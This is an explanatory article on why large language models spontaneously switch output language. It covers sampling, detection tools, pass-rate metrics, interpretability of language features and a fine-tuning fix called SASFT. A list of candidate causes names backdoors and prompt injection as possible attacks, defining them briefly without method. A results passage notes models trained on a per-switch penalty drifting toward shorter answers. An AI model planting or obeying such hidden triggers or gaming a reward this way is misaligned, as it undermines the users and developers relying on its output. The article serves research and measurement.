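# Spontaneous Language Switching in Large Language Models as a Sign of Faults or Attacks

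## What a spontaneous language switch is

A spontaneous language switch is a change in the language of a large language model's output that neither the prompt nor the task calls for. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (a model that reads and edits software for a user). The answer explains in three English sentences where a program calls a certain function, then switches to Korean to advise the user on what to change if they remove that function.

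Anyone who sees this will wonder whether the model is broken, hijacked, or working normally. In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 described stray Chinese in the Codex agent's messages and code and asked, "Is this something I should be concerned about?" Answering that requires knowing something about how a model produces text.

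### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A multilingual model has one vocabulary for all its languages. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, sorted the 151,936 tokens of Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, by script. They counted 94,666 tokens in Latin letters, 27,658 with Chinese or Japanese characters, 10,355 symbols such as digits and punctuation, and 19,257 for all other scripts. English shares the Latin tokens with Spanish, Vietnamese and most programming languages.

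To produce the next token, the model first computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, giving a token with score zᵢ the probability exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T), where T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A higher temperature spreads probability more evenly across the tokens. The software then usually discards the unlikely tokens. In nucleus sampling, a common method, it keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold p and rescales them to sum to one. It draws one of the remaining tokens at random, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

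*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy example of how a foreign word can be selected. The text so far is "the quick brown", and there are five candidates for the next token. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.365 for "fox", 0.210 for "dog", 0.156 for "cube", 0.141 for 狐狸 (Chinese for "fox") and 0.128 for "after". With p set to 0.75, the first three add up to only 0.731, so the Chinese word enters the nucleus. After rescaling, it has a 16% chance of selection. At a temperature of 0.5, the first three tokens pass the threshold and the Chinese word is excluded.

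The numbers in that example are invented, but Marchisio and colleagues also examined real output from Command R, a model made by their employer, Cohere. They found nine switches to English in 15 responses to Chinese prompts. The nucleus held an average of 3.56 tokens at those points and 1.61 elsewhere. Nine cases are very few, but they fit the idea that a switch is more likely where the model has several plausible continuations.

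Nothing in this procedure fixes the output language. An instruction such as "answer in English" is more input text, which shifts the probabilities without ruling out any token. A model stays in English because English tokens normally get nearly all the probability after English text. If the model produces a Korean token, that token becomes part of the text it uses to compute the next scores, and more Korean may follow.

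Greedy decoding removes the randomness from token selection but does not eliminate spontaneous switches. It always takes the most probable token, so a foreign token can appear only if the model ranks it first. Zhang and colleagues examined a small Qwen3 model at points in a translation task where a token from another language was among the candidates for sampling. A token in the right language was among the top three at 99.29% of those points, but the foreign token ranked first at 56.74% of them. Greedy decoding therefore lowered the share of this model's responses with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

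The random draw of tokens mattered more for Command R. Marchisio and colleagues checked its answers in six languages for stray English words, excluding answers with whole lines in the wrong language. The share of answers without stray English words was 97.2% under greedy decoding and 86.5% at a temperature of 1. Some switches therefore come from an unlucky draw, while others occur because the model gives the foreign token the highest probability.

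Many current models also write a reasoning trace, the text in which a model works on a problem before it gives its final answer. The same token-by-token procedure produces the trace and the answer, but they can be in different languages. In *Let's Think ⼀步⼀步*, Lin and Jurgens show a model that received a dilemma in Arabic about a young woman's job offer. It reasoned in Chinese, quoted a phrase in Arabic, and answered in English, "Selected action is (a)." The prompt had prescribed the English wording of the answer, but no instruction called for Chinese.

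### What counts as a switch

As the Arabic case shows, the presence of a second language proves little by itself. Much multilingual output is correct, and a usable definition has to exclude it. The clearest example is translation on request. Others are quotations, proper names, loanwords and technical terms, such as the English abbreviation "AI" in an otherwise Japanese sentence. Zhang and colleagues add requested explanations of foreign phrases, which require more than one language.

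Code and mathematics need separate treatment because they use Latin letters whatever the surrounding language. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, treat both as belonging to no language and place a switch at the first ordinary word in the new language. They therefore don't count equations in a Chinese paragraph as switches. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, a study of "unexpected code-switching", avoided most borderline cases by keeping only questions whose ideal answers would contain no Chinese, then looking for Chinese in the responses. They found some in models from three families (Gemma, Llama and Qwen), most often in answers that should have been in Thai or Arabic.

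Replies to a user who has changed language are harder to classify, because the right language depends on what the developer wants. *Query-Following vs Context-Anchoring* (Kim, Li Chen and Sotnikova, 2026) tested five models on 182 conversations in which the user changes language. When users moved from English into another language, the models followed them in 89–99% of cases. When users moved back into English, GPT-5 followed more than 95% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Command R+ did so less than 8% of the time. Both policies are defensible, and neither counts as spontaneous switching, because a model that follows its user has a reason to change language and a model that stays in the earlier language hasn't changed at all.

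Researchers have not settled on a term for spontaneous language switching. Marchisio and colleagues use "language confusion", but only for errors. Others write "code-switching" or "unexpected code-switching". "Language mixing" usually means the use of several languages within one reasoning trace.

### Four forms

The smallest form is a stray foreign token, a word or a few characters in text otherwise written in another language. Ace Linguist's *Code-Switching for Robots* (2026), a linguistics blog post, describes most present-day cases as single-word slips. Any one response is unlikely to contain one. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues had commercial models translate sentences into languages such as Hebrew and Thai, and found stray Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.57% of responses from GPT-5-Chat, 2.27% from the largest Qwen3 model they tested and none from Claude Sonnet 4. At the 2.27% rate,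 a product with millions of users would still produce many such slips a day.

A model can also switch languages mid-sentence, or between two sentences of one answer, and stay fluent, as in the Korean ending from Codex. Unlike a stray character, this kind of switch leaves the grammar and subject matter intact, so a reader of both languages could follow the whole answer.

Sometimes the whole answer is in the wrong language. *Agent responds in Japanese when I ask questions in Chinese*, a bug report to the makers of the code editor Cursor, describes an agent that first replied correctly in Chinese and then switched to Japanese, although there was no Japanese in the project files or the conversation. *Why does AI Studio suddenly switch to Chinese?*, a post on Google's developer forum from a user in the Netherlands, describes a reply in simplified Chinese that the user had to put through Google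 Translate. The reply was about a rainbow cat and a shadow monster, and may have been related to the user's project, which involved illustrations of characters.

Older models did this routinely. When Marchisio and colleagues prompted Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct (2024) in Korean, every response had at least one line that was not in Korean. Its successor, Llama 3.1, responded to every prompt in the same test with Korean on every line. An English reply from the older model was therefore ordinary behaviour and did not indicate a sudden fault.

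The remaining form is language mixing in a reasoning trace. Li and colleagues quote a model that wrote "the ratio of相似 triangles" in the middle of an English argument, where the Chinese word means "similar". Mixing can be limited to a single word, as here, or take over the entire trace, as in the Arabic dilemma. The final answer may show no sign of it, in which case a user who sees only the answer will not know that it happened.

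### How human code-switching differs

People who speak several languages also mix them, which linguists call code-switching. *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (2019) defines it as a shift from one language to another within a single utterance. According to the survey, some code-switching can be expected in almost every setting with multilingual speakers, and the most among peers who are about equally fluent in each language.

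Switching languages is useful to human speakers. *Code-switching functions in online advertisements on Snapchat* repeats a classic list of uses, including quoting people in their own words, addressing a particular listener, and repeating something in the other language to clarify it. In many experiments, switching takes more mental effort than staying in one language. *Codeswitching*, a paper based on recordings of spontaneous bilingual speech, proposes that speakers still benefit from it because they can use whichever language serves them best at that moment in a cooperative conversation.

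Switching between bilingual speakers is ordinarily cooperative because the listener knows both languages, but the Dutch user who received a reply in Chinese knew no Chinese. Ace Linguist suggests that such switches unsettle users because no human would make that choice, so they take it as a sign that something has gone wrong. Their reaction is understandable, but it relies on human standards and is not evidence about the machine.

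The contrast is also weaker in reasoning traces. In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) collected about 7,000 traces from 15 models, with prompts in 18 languages, and classified the switches by function, form and coherence (whether the mixed text reads naturally and uses the right terms). Many switches had a recognisable function. Models often translated part of the prompt into a language with more training data, or quoted the prompt in its original language while reasoning in another. Lin and Jurgens compare the translation to people falling back on their stronger language.

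The choice of languages was less humanlike. Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts often led to traces mostly in Chinese, though these languages are unrelated to Chinese and use different scripts. In response to Burmese prompts, the mixed-language text scored high for fluency but lower for the accuracy of its terms. "Function" in this scheme describes what the foreign words do in the text and does not establish that the model had a purpose in choosing them.

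### Earlier cases in machine translation and mT5

Wrong-language output is older than chatbots, though the early systems that produced it are no longer a guide to current models. Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation and Zero-Shot Translation*, studied a single network that translated among 100 languages. A token in front of each source sentence named the language to translate into. Every training pair included English, so the training data never paired French with German. When set to translate French into German, the network sometimes copied the French and sometimes mixed languages, as in "Les Member States have been consultedés". The researchers called this off-target translation and attributed it to the missing training pairs. Further training on artificial pairs, which the network made by translating its own training sentences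 into randomly chosen languages, cut the proportion of off-target output by about half.

Later that year, *mT5* (2020), the paper on Google's multilingual model of the same name, described "accidental translation". The researchers used only English examples to train the model to answer questions by copying a phrase from a passage, then tested it in other languages. Part of the copied phrase often came out in English. Usually this affected only a token or two before the model returned to the right language. The switch could also happen inside a word, as when the Russian for "chloroplast" came out as "chlorопласт", half in Latin letters and half in Cyrillic. The researchers reasoned that English-only training had steadily lowered the probability of every other language. When they mixed in a little of the original multilingual training, one part in a hundred, the rate of answers that did not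 match the passage fell by more than 70% for the two smallest models.

Both episodes had an identifiable cause in the training data, and the remedy for both was more varied data. Today's chat models and agents go through many more stages of training and run on far more complicated software, so a language switch in them has more possible causes.

### Candidate explanations

More than one of the following may be true of the same switch.

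- The random draw picked a foreign token that had a modest probability, and nothing is wrong with the model or the software.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward when a checker finds its final answer correct, has encouraged it to mix languages in its reasoning.
- Bad training data, such as spam, has taught the model to produce foreign words where they do not belong.
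- A fault in the software that serves the model, or in the rules that restrict its choice of tokens, has pushed it into text unlike anything it met in training.
- The model is failing to keep track of a long conversation or document, and has lost the language along with other things.
- Someone is attacking the model, either through a backdoor (behaviour planted in training that appears only when a trigger is present) or through prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the model reads).

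## How to detect and measure a switch

To choose between these explanations, an investigator first has to establish that a switch happened and how often the model switches when nothing is wrong. An investigator can read every answer in one conversation, but checking a million conversations requires an automatic procedure. A workable one has five steps: remove text that may legitimately be in another language, set the expected language, check the script, identify the language of each line or window of text, and send doubtful cases to another model to judge.

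### Legitimate foreign text and the expected language

*TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-switch detector for answers that should be in Chinese, Arabic, Korean or Japanese. It skips web and email addresses, function names, units of measurement, mathematical symbols, currency signs, emojis and any word that starts with a capital letter, since these are usually proper nouns. The researchers checked 10,937 of its detections by hand and found nine false ones, mostly due to uncommon emojis.

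These removals take almost no compute, but each one hides some real switches. The capital-letter rule would miss a stray "However" in a Korean answer, and it would miss most German nouns. The Codex user in the previous section found stray Chinese in the agent's code as well as its messages, so comments and text strings need a separate check even if the rest of the code is removed. For quotations, a safer rule is to exempt a foreign phrase only if it also appears in the prompt or in a document the model read.

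The expected language is the one specified by an explicit instruction ("reply in Turkish") or, if there is none, the language of the prompt. If the user changes language midway, the expected language depends on the developer's policy. Researchers can avoid ambiguous cases in controlled tests. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested translation and counted Latin letters as errors only where the human reference translation contained none. Live conversations have no reference answer, so this method works only for testing.

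The choice that matters most is whether to allow English words in a response. Choo and colleagues scored four small open models in four languages both ways. On average, 96.7% of responses passed when English words were allowed, and 63.3% passed when any English counted as an error. The measured switch rate for the same models is therefore about 3% or about 37%, depending on the rule.

### Script checks

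The Unicode standard records which script each character belongs to. A script check looks up each character and reports any that fall outside the expected scripts. Deng and colleagues did this with the GlotScript tool, counting any Han characters as Chinese, Cyrillic as Russian and Hangul as Korean.

A script check takes almost no compute, needs no training and can find a single Thai letter in a long English answer. It cannot find Spanish in an English answer, because both languages use Latin letters. Deng and colleagues limited their study to Chinese, Russian and Korean for this reason. The check can also miss Chinese words in a Japanese answer, since Japanese uses Han characters too.

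Spelling causes errors in both directions. Russian written in Latin letters passes the check, while a single Cyrillic "о" inside an English word fails it, although a reader would see nothing wrong. Checking while the model is generating text is harder because one token may hold only part of a character. Choo and colleagues let the model produce three more tokens before judging a candidate token.

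### Language identification

A detector needs language identification software to tell apart languages that share a script. For a text s, the software estimates the probability p(ℓ | s) of each language ℓ it supports and returns the most probable one. The widely used tool fastText bases its estimate on short sequences of characters. Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026), in *What Language is This?*, instead estimate how common each token is in each language, then pick the language in which the text would be most probable. Both methods took between 0.1 and 0.31 milliseconds per text in their tests, so running time is rarely an obstacle.

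Accuracy depends heavily on the text. It is usually measured by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that the tool detects). On three test sets limited to about 80 languages, fastText averaged between 0.990 and 0.998. When Meister and colleagues trained it on Wikipedia and tested it on short, noisy sentences in 201 languages, it averaged 0.16, and their own method averaged 0.42. On 14 regional varieties, such as Bosnian and Croatian, fastText averaged 0.53 and their method averaged 0.72. Part of that gap comes from three varieties with very little training data, on which fastText scored zero.

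*CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) tested four language-identification tools on sentences that averaged six to nine words and used only words common to two neighbouring languages. F1 ranged from 0.71 to 0.96 for Czech, Spanish, Norwegian and Danish. Some sentences, such as "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), are correct in both Czech and Slovak. OpenLID labelled 91% of these sentences as Czech, while fastText labelled 62% of them as Slovak. An answer written entirely in Czech could therefore appear to switch to Slovak and back, depending on the tool. Three of the four tools scored zero on text in Cyrillic languages that had been rewritten in Latin letters.

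There are several ways to limit these errors, each with a price:

- Marchisio and colleagues ran fastText only on lines of more than four words, which leaves shorter switches to other checks.
- Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, labelled a line "unknown" if the tool's confidence was below 0.5. Such lines were usually mostly symbols or a mixture of languages, so the rule also discards some of the text that a search for switches is meant to find.
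- Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026), in *OpenLID-v3*, found that combining tools made detections more precise but substantially reduced coverage of languages with little training data.
- An operator can restrict the tool to the languages that a product is likely to produce. Meister and colleagues' method allows this without retraining, but the tool will then mislabel any language that is not on the list.

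The unit of text matters as much as the tool. Most studies split a response at its line breaks, but a line can be a 100-word paragraph, in which a short foreign phrase has little effect on the result. The alternative is a sliding window, a fixed number of words that moves through the text one word at a time. A short window locates a switch more precisely, but the tool is least reliable on short text. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so they need word-splitting software or a window measured in characters.

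### A model as judge

A language model can read the prompt and the answer together and give an opinion on whether the task called for the foreign words, which scripts and probabilities cannot settle. This takes a model call for each case, so it makes sense only for the few that remain doubtful after the earlier steps. It cannot recover a switch that those steps missed.

The published evidence on language-model judges is limited and dated. Marchisio and colleagues rejected them in 2024, citing F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.86 for finding individual words in another language. Meister and colleagues cite a 2024 report by Chen and colleagues that ChatGPT scored close to zero on more than half of 670 languages. Today's models are far stronger, so an operator would have to measure a current judge's error rate on hand-labelled examples from their own product. Zhang and colleagues instead had people decide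 whether the English words in a model's translations were natural.

### The metrics

Once a detector has marked the switches, the simplest metric is the code-switching ratio used by Deng and colleagues, which is a switch rate for one language:

r = (1/N) × Σᵢ I(response i contains text in language l)

N is the number of responses, and I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The ratio depends on l, so a model with a ratio of zero for Chinese may still switch to Korean.

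Marchisio and colleagues introduced three metrics in 2024 with their Language Confusion Benchmark, a set of 7,100 prompts in 15 languages. Suppose that a model gives n responses, that a of them have at least one line in the wrong language, and that b of the remaining responses have at least one wrong word. Then:

- Line-level pass rate: LPR = (n − a) / n
- Word-level pass rate: WPR = (n − a − b) / (n − a)
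- Language confusion pass rate: LCPR = 2 × LPR × WPR / (LPR + WPR)

A word counts as wrong if it is a lower-case English dictionary word in a language with a non-Latin script, or if it contains a character from another script in a language written in Latin letters. The combined rate is useful because the word-level pass rate can be high even when most answers are in the wrong language. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and one in Arabic, its word-level pass rate may be 100%, because the calculation leaves out the English answers. Its line-level rate is 1%, and the combined rate is 2%.

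Later work changed both the metrics and the prompts. *Large Language Models are Easily Confused* (2024) replaced pass or fail with a graded measure, "language confusion entropy". Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, kept the line-level pass rate and added line-level accuracy, the share of lines in the correct language. Zhang and colleagues stopped using the benchmark because some of its prompts call for more than one language and its language detector sometimes makes mistakes. Choo and colleagues kept the prompts and added others, but used "word pass rate" to mean the share of all words that pass. When they allowed English, that share was 99.92%, while the share of responses in which every word passed was 96.68%. Figures called "WPR" in different papers are therefore not always comparable.

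Any metric that fails a response for one wrong word also penalises length. If each word has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, about 99% of 100-word answers will pass but only about 90% of 1,000-word answers. Choo and colleagues trained four models with a reward of +1 for a clean response and −1 for a response with a switch, and three of them began to write shorter answers, probably for this reason.

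For reasoning traces, Wang and colleagues used entropy, which measures how evenly the text is spread over several languages. If pℓ is the share of lines in language ℓ, then:

H = −Σℓ pℓ log pℓ

A text in one language has an entropy (H) of 0. For a text that is half English, 30% Chinese and 20% French, H is 1.03 with natural logarithms, or 1.49 with logarithms to base 2. Entropy does not depend on which language was expected, so an Arabic prompt with a trace entirely in Chinese also scores 0. Wang and colleagues averaged the language shares over all traces before they computed H. This method would give 50 purely English traces and 50 purely Chinese ones a score of 0.69 with natural logarithms, although no single trace mixes languages.

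### One answer scored by every metric

In this example, 100 answers should be in English, and each has five lines of 40 words. Ninety-nine are entirely in English. The other adds 12 words in another language after its 200 English words. The table assumes that the identification tool labels each line by the language of most of its words.

| Metric | Korean tail on the last English line | Korean tail on its own line | Spanish tail on the last English line |
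|---|---|---|---|
| Code-switching ratio for the tail's language, by script check | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Line-level pass rate | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Word-level pass rate | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Language confusion pass rate | 99.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Share of lines in the correct language | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Share of words that pass a script check | 99.94% | 99.94% | 100% |
| Entropy of the affected answer, by lines | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

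A single line break changes which pass rate counts the Korean tail and raises the entropy from 0 to 0.45. Counting words instead of lines would give an entropy of 0.22 in both Korean cases. The code-switching ratio would be zero if the investigator looked only for Chinese.

None of the metrics detects the Spanish tail when it shares a line with English, but a short enough sliding window can. In a 50-word window, at most 24% of the words are Spanish, so the tool will probably label it English. The last three 10-word windows contain only Spanish. The tool may mislabel such short texts, so it is safer to report a switch only when several neighbouring windows give the same result.

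Published results show similar disagreements. Nie and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had a nearly perfect line-level pass rate. Choo and colleagues checked individual words and found that about 9% of the same model's Korean responses contained text that was neither Korean nor English. When Zhang and colleagues had the model translate sentences, 8.4% of its responses contained stray Latin letters. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap, but a line-level check would miss most single-word slips on any task.

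### How often models switch

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues published the broadest comparison of commercial models, testing 14 on translation. Besides the stray Chinese and Japanese characters described earlier, they counted stray Latin letters, which were more common in every model. These letters appeared in 0.35% of responses from Claude Sonnet 4, 0.50% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.67% from GPT-5-Chat, 1.21% from Grok 4 and 5.07% from the largest Qwen3 model. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures indicate a typical range, not the rates of current models.

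Newer or larger models did not always switch languages less often. DeepSeek's V3.1 produced stray Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.67% of responses, compared with 0.14% for an earlier version. GPT-5-mini did so in 0.04%, far less often than the larger GPT-5-Chat. A rise in the switch rate after a model update may therefore reflect the new model's normal behaviour.

Pass rates differ considerably by expected language. In the tests by Choo and colleagues, with English allowed, Llama 3.1 8B passed on 99.7% of responses in Chinese and 99.6% in Japanese, but on 93.5% in Arabic and 91.0% in Korean. The Japanese rate may be high partly because the detector cannot distinguish Chinese words from Japanese ones written in the same characters.

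Temperature affects some languages far more than others. Japanese and Chinese accounted for most of Command R's overall decline, described earlier. Marchisio and colleagues found that moving from greedy decoding to a temperature of 1 lowered the model's share of answers without stray English words from 96.9% to 74.5% in Japanese and from 95.9% to 74.7% in Chinese, but only from 97.6% to 95.9% in Arabic. At their low default temperature, narrowing the nucleus from a p of 0.75 to 0.1 raised the average only from 96.3% to 97.4%.

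Models also switch more often when the prompt is in one language and asks for an answer in another. In the same 2024 tests, GPT-4o's line-level pass rate was 98.9% when the prompt and answer were in the same language, and 92.4% when an English prompt asked for another language. For Command R, the rates were 98.6% and 68.1%. Command R passed about 85% of the time when the language instruction was separate from the task, at the start or end of the prompt, but 69% when it was part of the task, as in "Write an essay in Korean". Complex prompts caused more switches than simple ones, but the researchers found no clear relationship between prompt length and switching.

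## What happens inside a model before it switches

The checks described so far work on finished text. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also examine the computation that produced the first foreign token, as several groups did in 2025 and 2026. Two different problems can lie behind text that looks the same, and this work helps distinguish a model that can no longer do its task properly from one that works normally but starts from a wrong premise about which language to use.

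### Activations and layers

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, the activation, and revises it in a series of layers. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 36 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer reads the current list and adds something to it. In the notation of Nie and colleagues, for token i and layer l:

hᵢˡ = hᵢˡ⁻¹ + Aᵢˡ + Fᵢˡ

Here h is the activation. A is the output of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and F is the output of the feed-forward network, which works on one token at a time. In Llama 3 8B, the feed-forward network in each layer has 14,336 neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by an amount that depends on the input. After the last layer, the model converts the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

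The first foreign token therefore depends on the activation at the token just before it. Anything that raises the scores of Korean tokens at that point makes a switch to Korean more likely.

### Where the output language takes shape

In Llama 3 8B, an older model that often switches to English, the output language emerges in the late layers. Nie and colleagues examined the model with TunedLens, a tool that estimates which tokens a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. For responses to Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese prompts, they looked at the ten most likely tokens at each layer just before a switch. In responses that didn't switch, they looked just before a correct token. English tokens dominated the early and middle layers in both groups. In the last few layers, tokens in the right language overtook them in the correct responses but not in the responses that switched.

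The researchers replaced the first wrong token in each faulty response with the token that a multilingual fine-tuned version of the same model had produced for that prompt. This raised the average line-level pass rate across 15 languages from 36.5% to 68.9%, closing just over half of the gap to the fine-tuned version's 96.8%.

Nie and colleagues then scored each neuron by how much it raised the log probability of the wrong token. The 300 highest-scoring neurons in each sample were concentrated in the final layers, and most of them scored far lower in the fine-tuned version. For most languages, editing just 100 neurons reduced switching about as much as multilingual fine-tuning did. These results concern a model that falls back on English, the main language of its training data, so they don't explain why an English answer would turn into Korean.

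A fault at this late stage can leave the content of an answer intact. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), researchers switched off 1,000 neurons in Llama 3 8B that help move activations towards the output language. Many answers became gibberish, but some were coherent and on topic in a different language, such as English. Switching off 1,000 neurons of another type produced only gibberish.

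Many earlier studies placed language information mainly in the first and last layers and described the middle layers as more or less language-neutral. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, challenged this view using Llama 3.2 1B, a small 16-layer model. They fed it 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and computed the average activation for each language. In the first, eighth and last layers, at least 98% of sentences lay closest to their own language's average, and the separation was only slightly weaker in the middle.

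This is compatible with the late emergence that Nie and colleagues observed, because Martins and Dunn measured what an activation encodes about text the model has already processed, while TunedLens estimates what the model would output next. A middle layer can encode that a prompt is in Turkish and still favour English tokens.

Martins and Dunn also tested 70 sentences that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). The activations started out closer to Portuguese but moved towards Spanish from the fourth layer, even though nothing in the sentences indicated one language over the other.

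### From neurons to language features

Single neurons make a poor gauge of the output language. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), language-specific neurons are numerous and occur throughout the model, and no single neuron that the researchers found controls the output language by itself. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation into features that are easier to interpret. For an activation x, it works in three steps:

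1. It computes a raw value for every feature, called the pre-activation: f(x) = W_enc x + b_enc.
2. It sets negative values to zero, which gives the feature activations: a(x) = ReLU(f(x)).
3. It rebuilds the original activation from them: x̂ = W_dec a(x) + b_dec.

Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b so that x̂ comes close to x while few features are active at once. The autoencoder has many more features than the activation has numbers. The autoencoders that Alibaba's Qwen team released for Qwen3-8B have about 65,000 features, of which at most 50 or 100 can be active on any token. Each column of W_dec is the direction, d, of one feature. The autoencoder adds d to the rebuilt activation in proportion to that feature's strength.

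To find the features that belong to a language L, Deng and colleagues used a monolinguality score. For a feature s, it is:

ν = μ − γ

μ is the mean activation of the feature on text in L. γ is its mean activation on text in each other language, averaged over those languages. Suppose that a feature averages 8 on Chinese text, and 1, 0 and 0.5 on Thai, Arabic and English. Then μ is 8, γ is 0.5 and the score is 7.5. The features with the highest scores for Chinese count as Chinese features.

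Because the score γ is an average, a feature that is equally strong on Chinese and Japanese can still get a high Chinese score if it stays near zero in many other languages. This weakness matters for languages that are related or share a script. The choice of autoencoder seems to matter less. Deng and colleagues compared six autoencoder settings and found that the top Chinese and Korean features usually had a cosine similarity above 0.85 across settings, where 1 means an identical direction.

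A high score shows only that a feature correlates with text in a language. *CRANE* (2026), a study of language-specific neurons, points out that a component can respond selectively to a language without being necessary for it. To find out whether a feature affects the output, researchers have to change the feature and check whether the output changes.

### The rise before a switch

Deng and colleagues first collected the responses that switched to Chinese in their earlier test for unwanted Chinese, which gave 34,996 prompts to five models. They aligned these responses at the first Chinese token and averaged the pre-activation of the Chinese feature at each position. The average rose gradually over the tokens before the switch. The Qwen Team (2026) presented the same analysis in *Qwen-Scope* and reported that the feature peaked at the switch in all five models.

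Part of this pattern is expected. The researchers selected the feature because it is strong on Chinese text, so it should be high at the first Chinese token. It should also be raised at the token just before, because the model uses that activation to compute the Chinese token's score. The earlier rise is more informative, but an average can mislead here too. If the feature jumps suddenly in each response, but two tokens before the switch in one and six tokens before it in another, the average will show a smooth climb that no single response contains.

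Neither study compared these responses with ones that stayed in the right language. The Chinese feature might rise just as far in many ordinary responses, for instance when the subject is China, and then fall without a switch. The rise is therefore a plausible predictor of switching, but neither study tested it.

*Qwen-Scope* includes such a comparison for a different fault, endless repetition. In an example from Qwen3-8B, a repetition feature rose sharply when the model began to loop and stayed near zero in a response that did not loop. But the same feature was also highly active in harmless cases, such as when a user asked the model to repeat a question. A language feature probably has a similar limitation, because a requested Chinese translation should activate the Chinese feature as strongly as an unwanted Chinese sentence.

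### Subtracting and adding the feature

The evidence that the feature affects the output is much better. Deng and colleagues went back to the token just before each switch, subtracted the Chinese feature from the activation at the final layer, and let the model continue:

x′ = x − λd

Here λ sets the size of the change. Subtracting the feature lowered the code-switching ratio to Chinese, and a larger λ lowered it further. Subtracting the English feature made almost no difference, which rules out that any similar disturbance would prevent a switch.

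They also ran the experiment in reverse, on 100 responses that contained no unwanted Chinese. Adding the Chinese feature at a randomly chosen token in each response caused switches in every model, and more of them as λ increased, while adding the English feature had little effect, as before. *Qwen-Scope* describes a single case in which an English answer had slipped into Chinese. The team ranked the features active in the answer, found a strong Chinese feature, and suppressed it, after which the answer stayed in English.

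Deng and colleagues show that changing the activation of a language feature changes the language a model uses, and they conclude that the activation "causally determines" the language. But they made the change at the last layer, where little computation remains before the model scores the next token, so a direction associated with Chinese could be expected to favour Chinese tokens. The experiments also don't show why the feature's activation was high before a switch. The cause could be an ambiguous phrase, a habit from training or a fault earlier in the computation.

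The method is also awkward as a repair because large changes, or changes at many layers, can damage a model's other abilities. The researchers had to subtract a lot to prevent most switches, probably because earlier layers also carry the language features.

### Training a model to keep the feature low

For these reasons, Deng and colleagues moved the correction into training. Their method, SASFT, adds a second term to the usual loss of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example responses. For an unwanted language L, the loss is:

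L_training = L_cross-entropy + w × L_reduce

L_reduce = E_{j≠L} E_{x in j} [ Σₛ ReLU(fₛ(x) − αⱼ) ]

The cross-entropy term is the ordinary penalty for giving low probability to the example response. The second term covers text in every language j other than L, and adds up how far each feature s of language L rises above αⱼ, its usual level on text in language j. E is an average, and w is the weight of the second term. If a Chinese feature averages −2 on Thai text but reaches 1 at some token, that token adds 3 to the sum. A value below −2 would add nothing.

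In the larger of two training sets, the full method, which uses the average level as its threshold, lowered the rate at which Gemma 2 2B switched to Russian from 0.57% to 0.22%. Replacing that threshold with zero raised the rate to 0.90% instead.

The researchers compared SASFT with three alternatives: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with a language-consistency reward, and fine-tuning with a direct penalty on the probability of tokens in the unwanted language. The table shows the percentage of responses with at least one switch after training on about 210,000 examples, most of them in English and the language under study.

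| Model | To Chinese: ordinary | To Chinese: reward | To Chinese: token penalty | To Chinese: SASFT | To Russian: ordinary → SASFT | To Korean: ordinary → SASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.57 → 0.22 | 3.45 → 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.12 → 0.01 | 0.81 → 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.57 → 0.46 |
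| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.36 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.16 → 0.07 | 0.43 → 0.07 |

Each rate for Chinese comes from 27,568 responses to Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese prompts, so the fall from 0.81% to 0.22% for Qwen3 1.7B means about 61 affected responses instead of 223. One figure in the table is doubtful. The paper gives 0.70% for Qwen3 8B with the reward and describes this as a 14% reduction, but a fall from 0.96% to 0.70% would be a 27% reduction.

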